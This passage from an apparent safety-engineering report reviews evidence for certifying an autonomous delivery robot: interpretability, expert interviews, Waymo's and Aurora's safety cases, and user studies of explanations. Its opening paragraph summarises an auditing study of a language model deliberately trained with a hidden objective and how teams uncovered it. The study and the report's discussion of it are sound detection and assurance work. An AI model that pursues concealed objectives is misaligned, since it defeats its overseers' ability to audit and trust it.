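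Clymer and colleagues also proposed testbeds, in which evaluators build a model with a known fault and test whether developers can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), asking four teams to investigate a language model they had trained with a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and because the fourth team lacked both kinds of access, the result doesn't separate the value of interpretability from that of the training data.

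Interpretability is now recognised in descriptions of safety cases. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence, but also state that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal terms. That statement is too sweeping for individual features whose effects researchers have measured, but it is still reasonable for a whole model. The 2024 rating of weak to moderate practicality therefore remains fair for claims about everything inside a large policy.

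### What certification experts expect

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification between January and March 2024 for their paper on explainable AI (XAI), *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. The experts saw explanations as useful for revealing biases and failures during development, but disagreed about certification. Some wanted developers to use interpretable models wherever possible, while others preferred to certify a system by its outcomes.

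Fresz and colleagues expect explanations to have a limited effect on certification, because certification depends on complete and correct information about a system. An explanation that is usually right can help an engineer find a bug, because the engineer will check it. The same explanation is much weaker evidence for a certifier who relies on it to conclude that there are no bugs. The study's fifteen interviews can reveal which arguments experts use, but not how common each view is.

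In a later summary of two studies of practitioners, Fresz concludes that certification will rest mainly on analysing how developers created the system, with explanations and formal verification as aids. This fits the UN rules for driverless vehicles, which rely heavily on an audited safety management system. A concept layer can also provide evidence about the development process, for example if the developer can show that a concept test exposed a fault, led to a repair and then confirmed that the repair worked.

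### What driverless-vehicle companies rely on

Waymo's safety case has absence of unreasonable risk as its top-level goal, as Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023) explained. The company's more recent account of how it approves a release is Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, which sets out twelve criteria. They include:

- **System safety:** Engineers identify hazards and their causes, including functional insufficiencies, and reduce any risk above a target.
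- **Collision avoidance:** Tests compare the vehicle with a behavioural benchmark in conflicts that other road users start. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.
- **Predicted collision risk:** Analysts combine real and simulated collisions and compare the rate per million miles with a human benchmark, separately for each level of severity.
- **Vulnerable road users:** Analysts examine notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and others across all the criteria.

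Other criteria cover cybersecurity, requirements testing, traffic rules, obstruction of other traffic and high-severity risks. None of these requires interpretability, and the paper states that its criteria do not depend on the system's architecture. It also gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not what result it requires. According to Favarò and colleagues, no single method covers all the risks, and results from the road serve to confirm predictions made before release.

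Evidence about the readable values that Waymo uses to validate driving decisions could still fit under system safety or requirements testing. The company has also used its architecture to seek public trust. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo, which had previously relied on statistics, published details of its design after several deadly incidents involving pets. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned about competitors' single end-to-end systems, saying that even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison, and an assessor would want test results for both designs.

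Aurora, which began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025, publishes its safety case framework as a GSN tree. The top goal is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five supporting goals are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and none of them requires interpretability. Aurora also promotes what it calls "Verifiable AI", in which learned components must follow explicitly stated rules. An engineer can check compliance with these rules without knowing why the network proposed a manoeuvre.

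Both companies use readable components to support their engineering, but they base their published arguments for release mainly on hazard analysis, testing, operating procedures and performance. The delivery robot's developer can do the same and include concept evidence where it answers a specific defeater.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if the reviewer makes better judgements with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction and others could not. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the model's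 workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) gave 54 participants a task closer to an assessor's. They judged whether dog-breed classifiers, some of them defective, were ready for sale, and saw heat maps of the image areas behind each prediction. Participants relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right and failed to identify the defective classifiers from the heat maps.

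Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze themselves. On easy mazes, where the explanation saved little effort, it did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted.

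None of these participants was assessing a robot, so the effects may differ in size for robot reviewers. The maze result is encouraging for a concept layer, because a reviewer can quickly compare "person in path: yes" with a video frame. The apartment result suggests a risk, because a reviewer who sees "person in path: no" next to a dark image may stop looking for a person. Reviewers should therefore label the clip before they see the concept values, much as the DeepMind reviewers recommend forming an independent judgement first.

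The assessor's organisation could also test its reviewers by planting faults in incident logs and showing the concept values to only half of the reviewers. If the values raised the share of faults found from 50% to 70%, the test would need about 90 independent judgements of faulty logs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test should also include fault-free logs, because reviewers who report a fault in every log would find all the planted ones.
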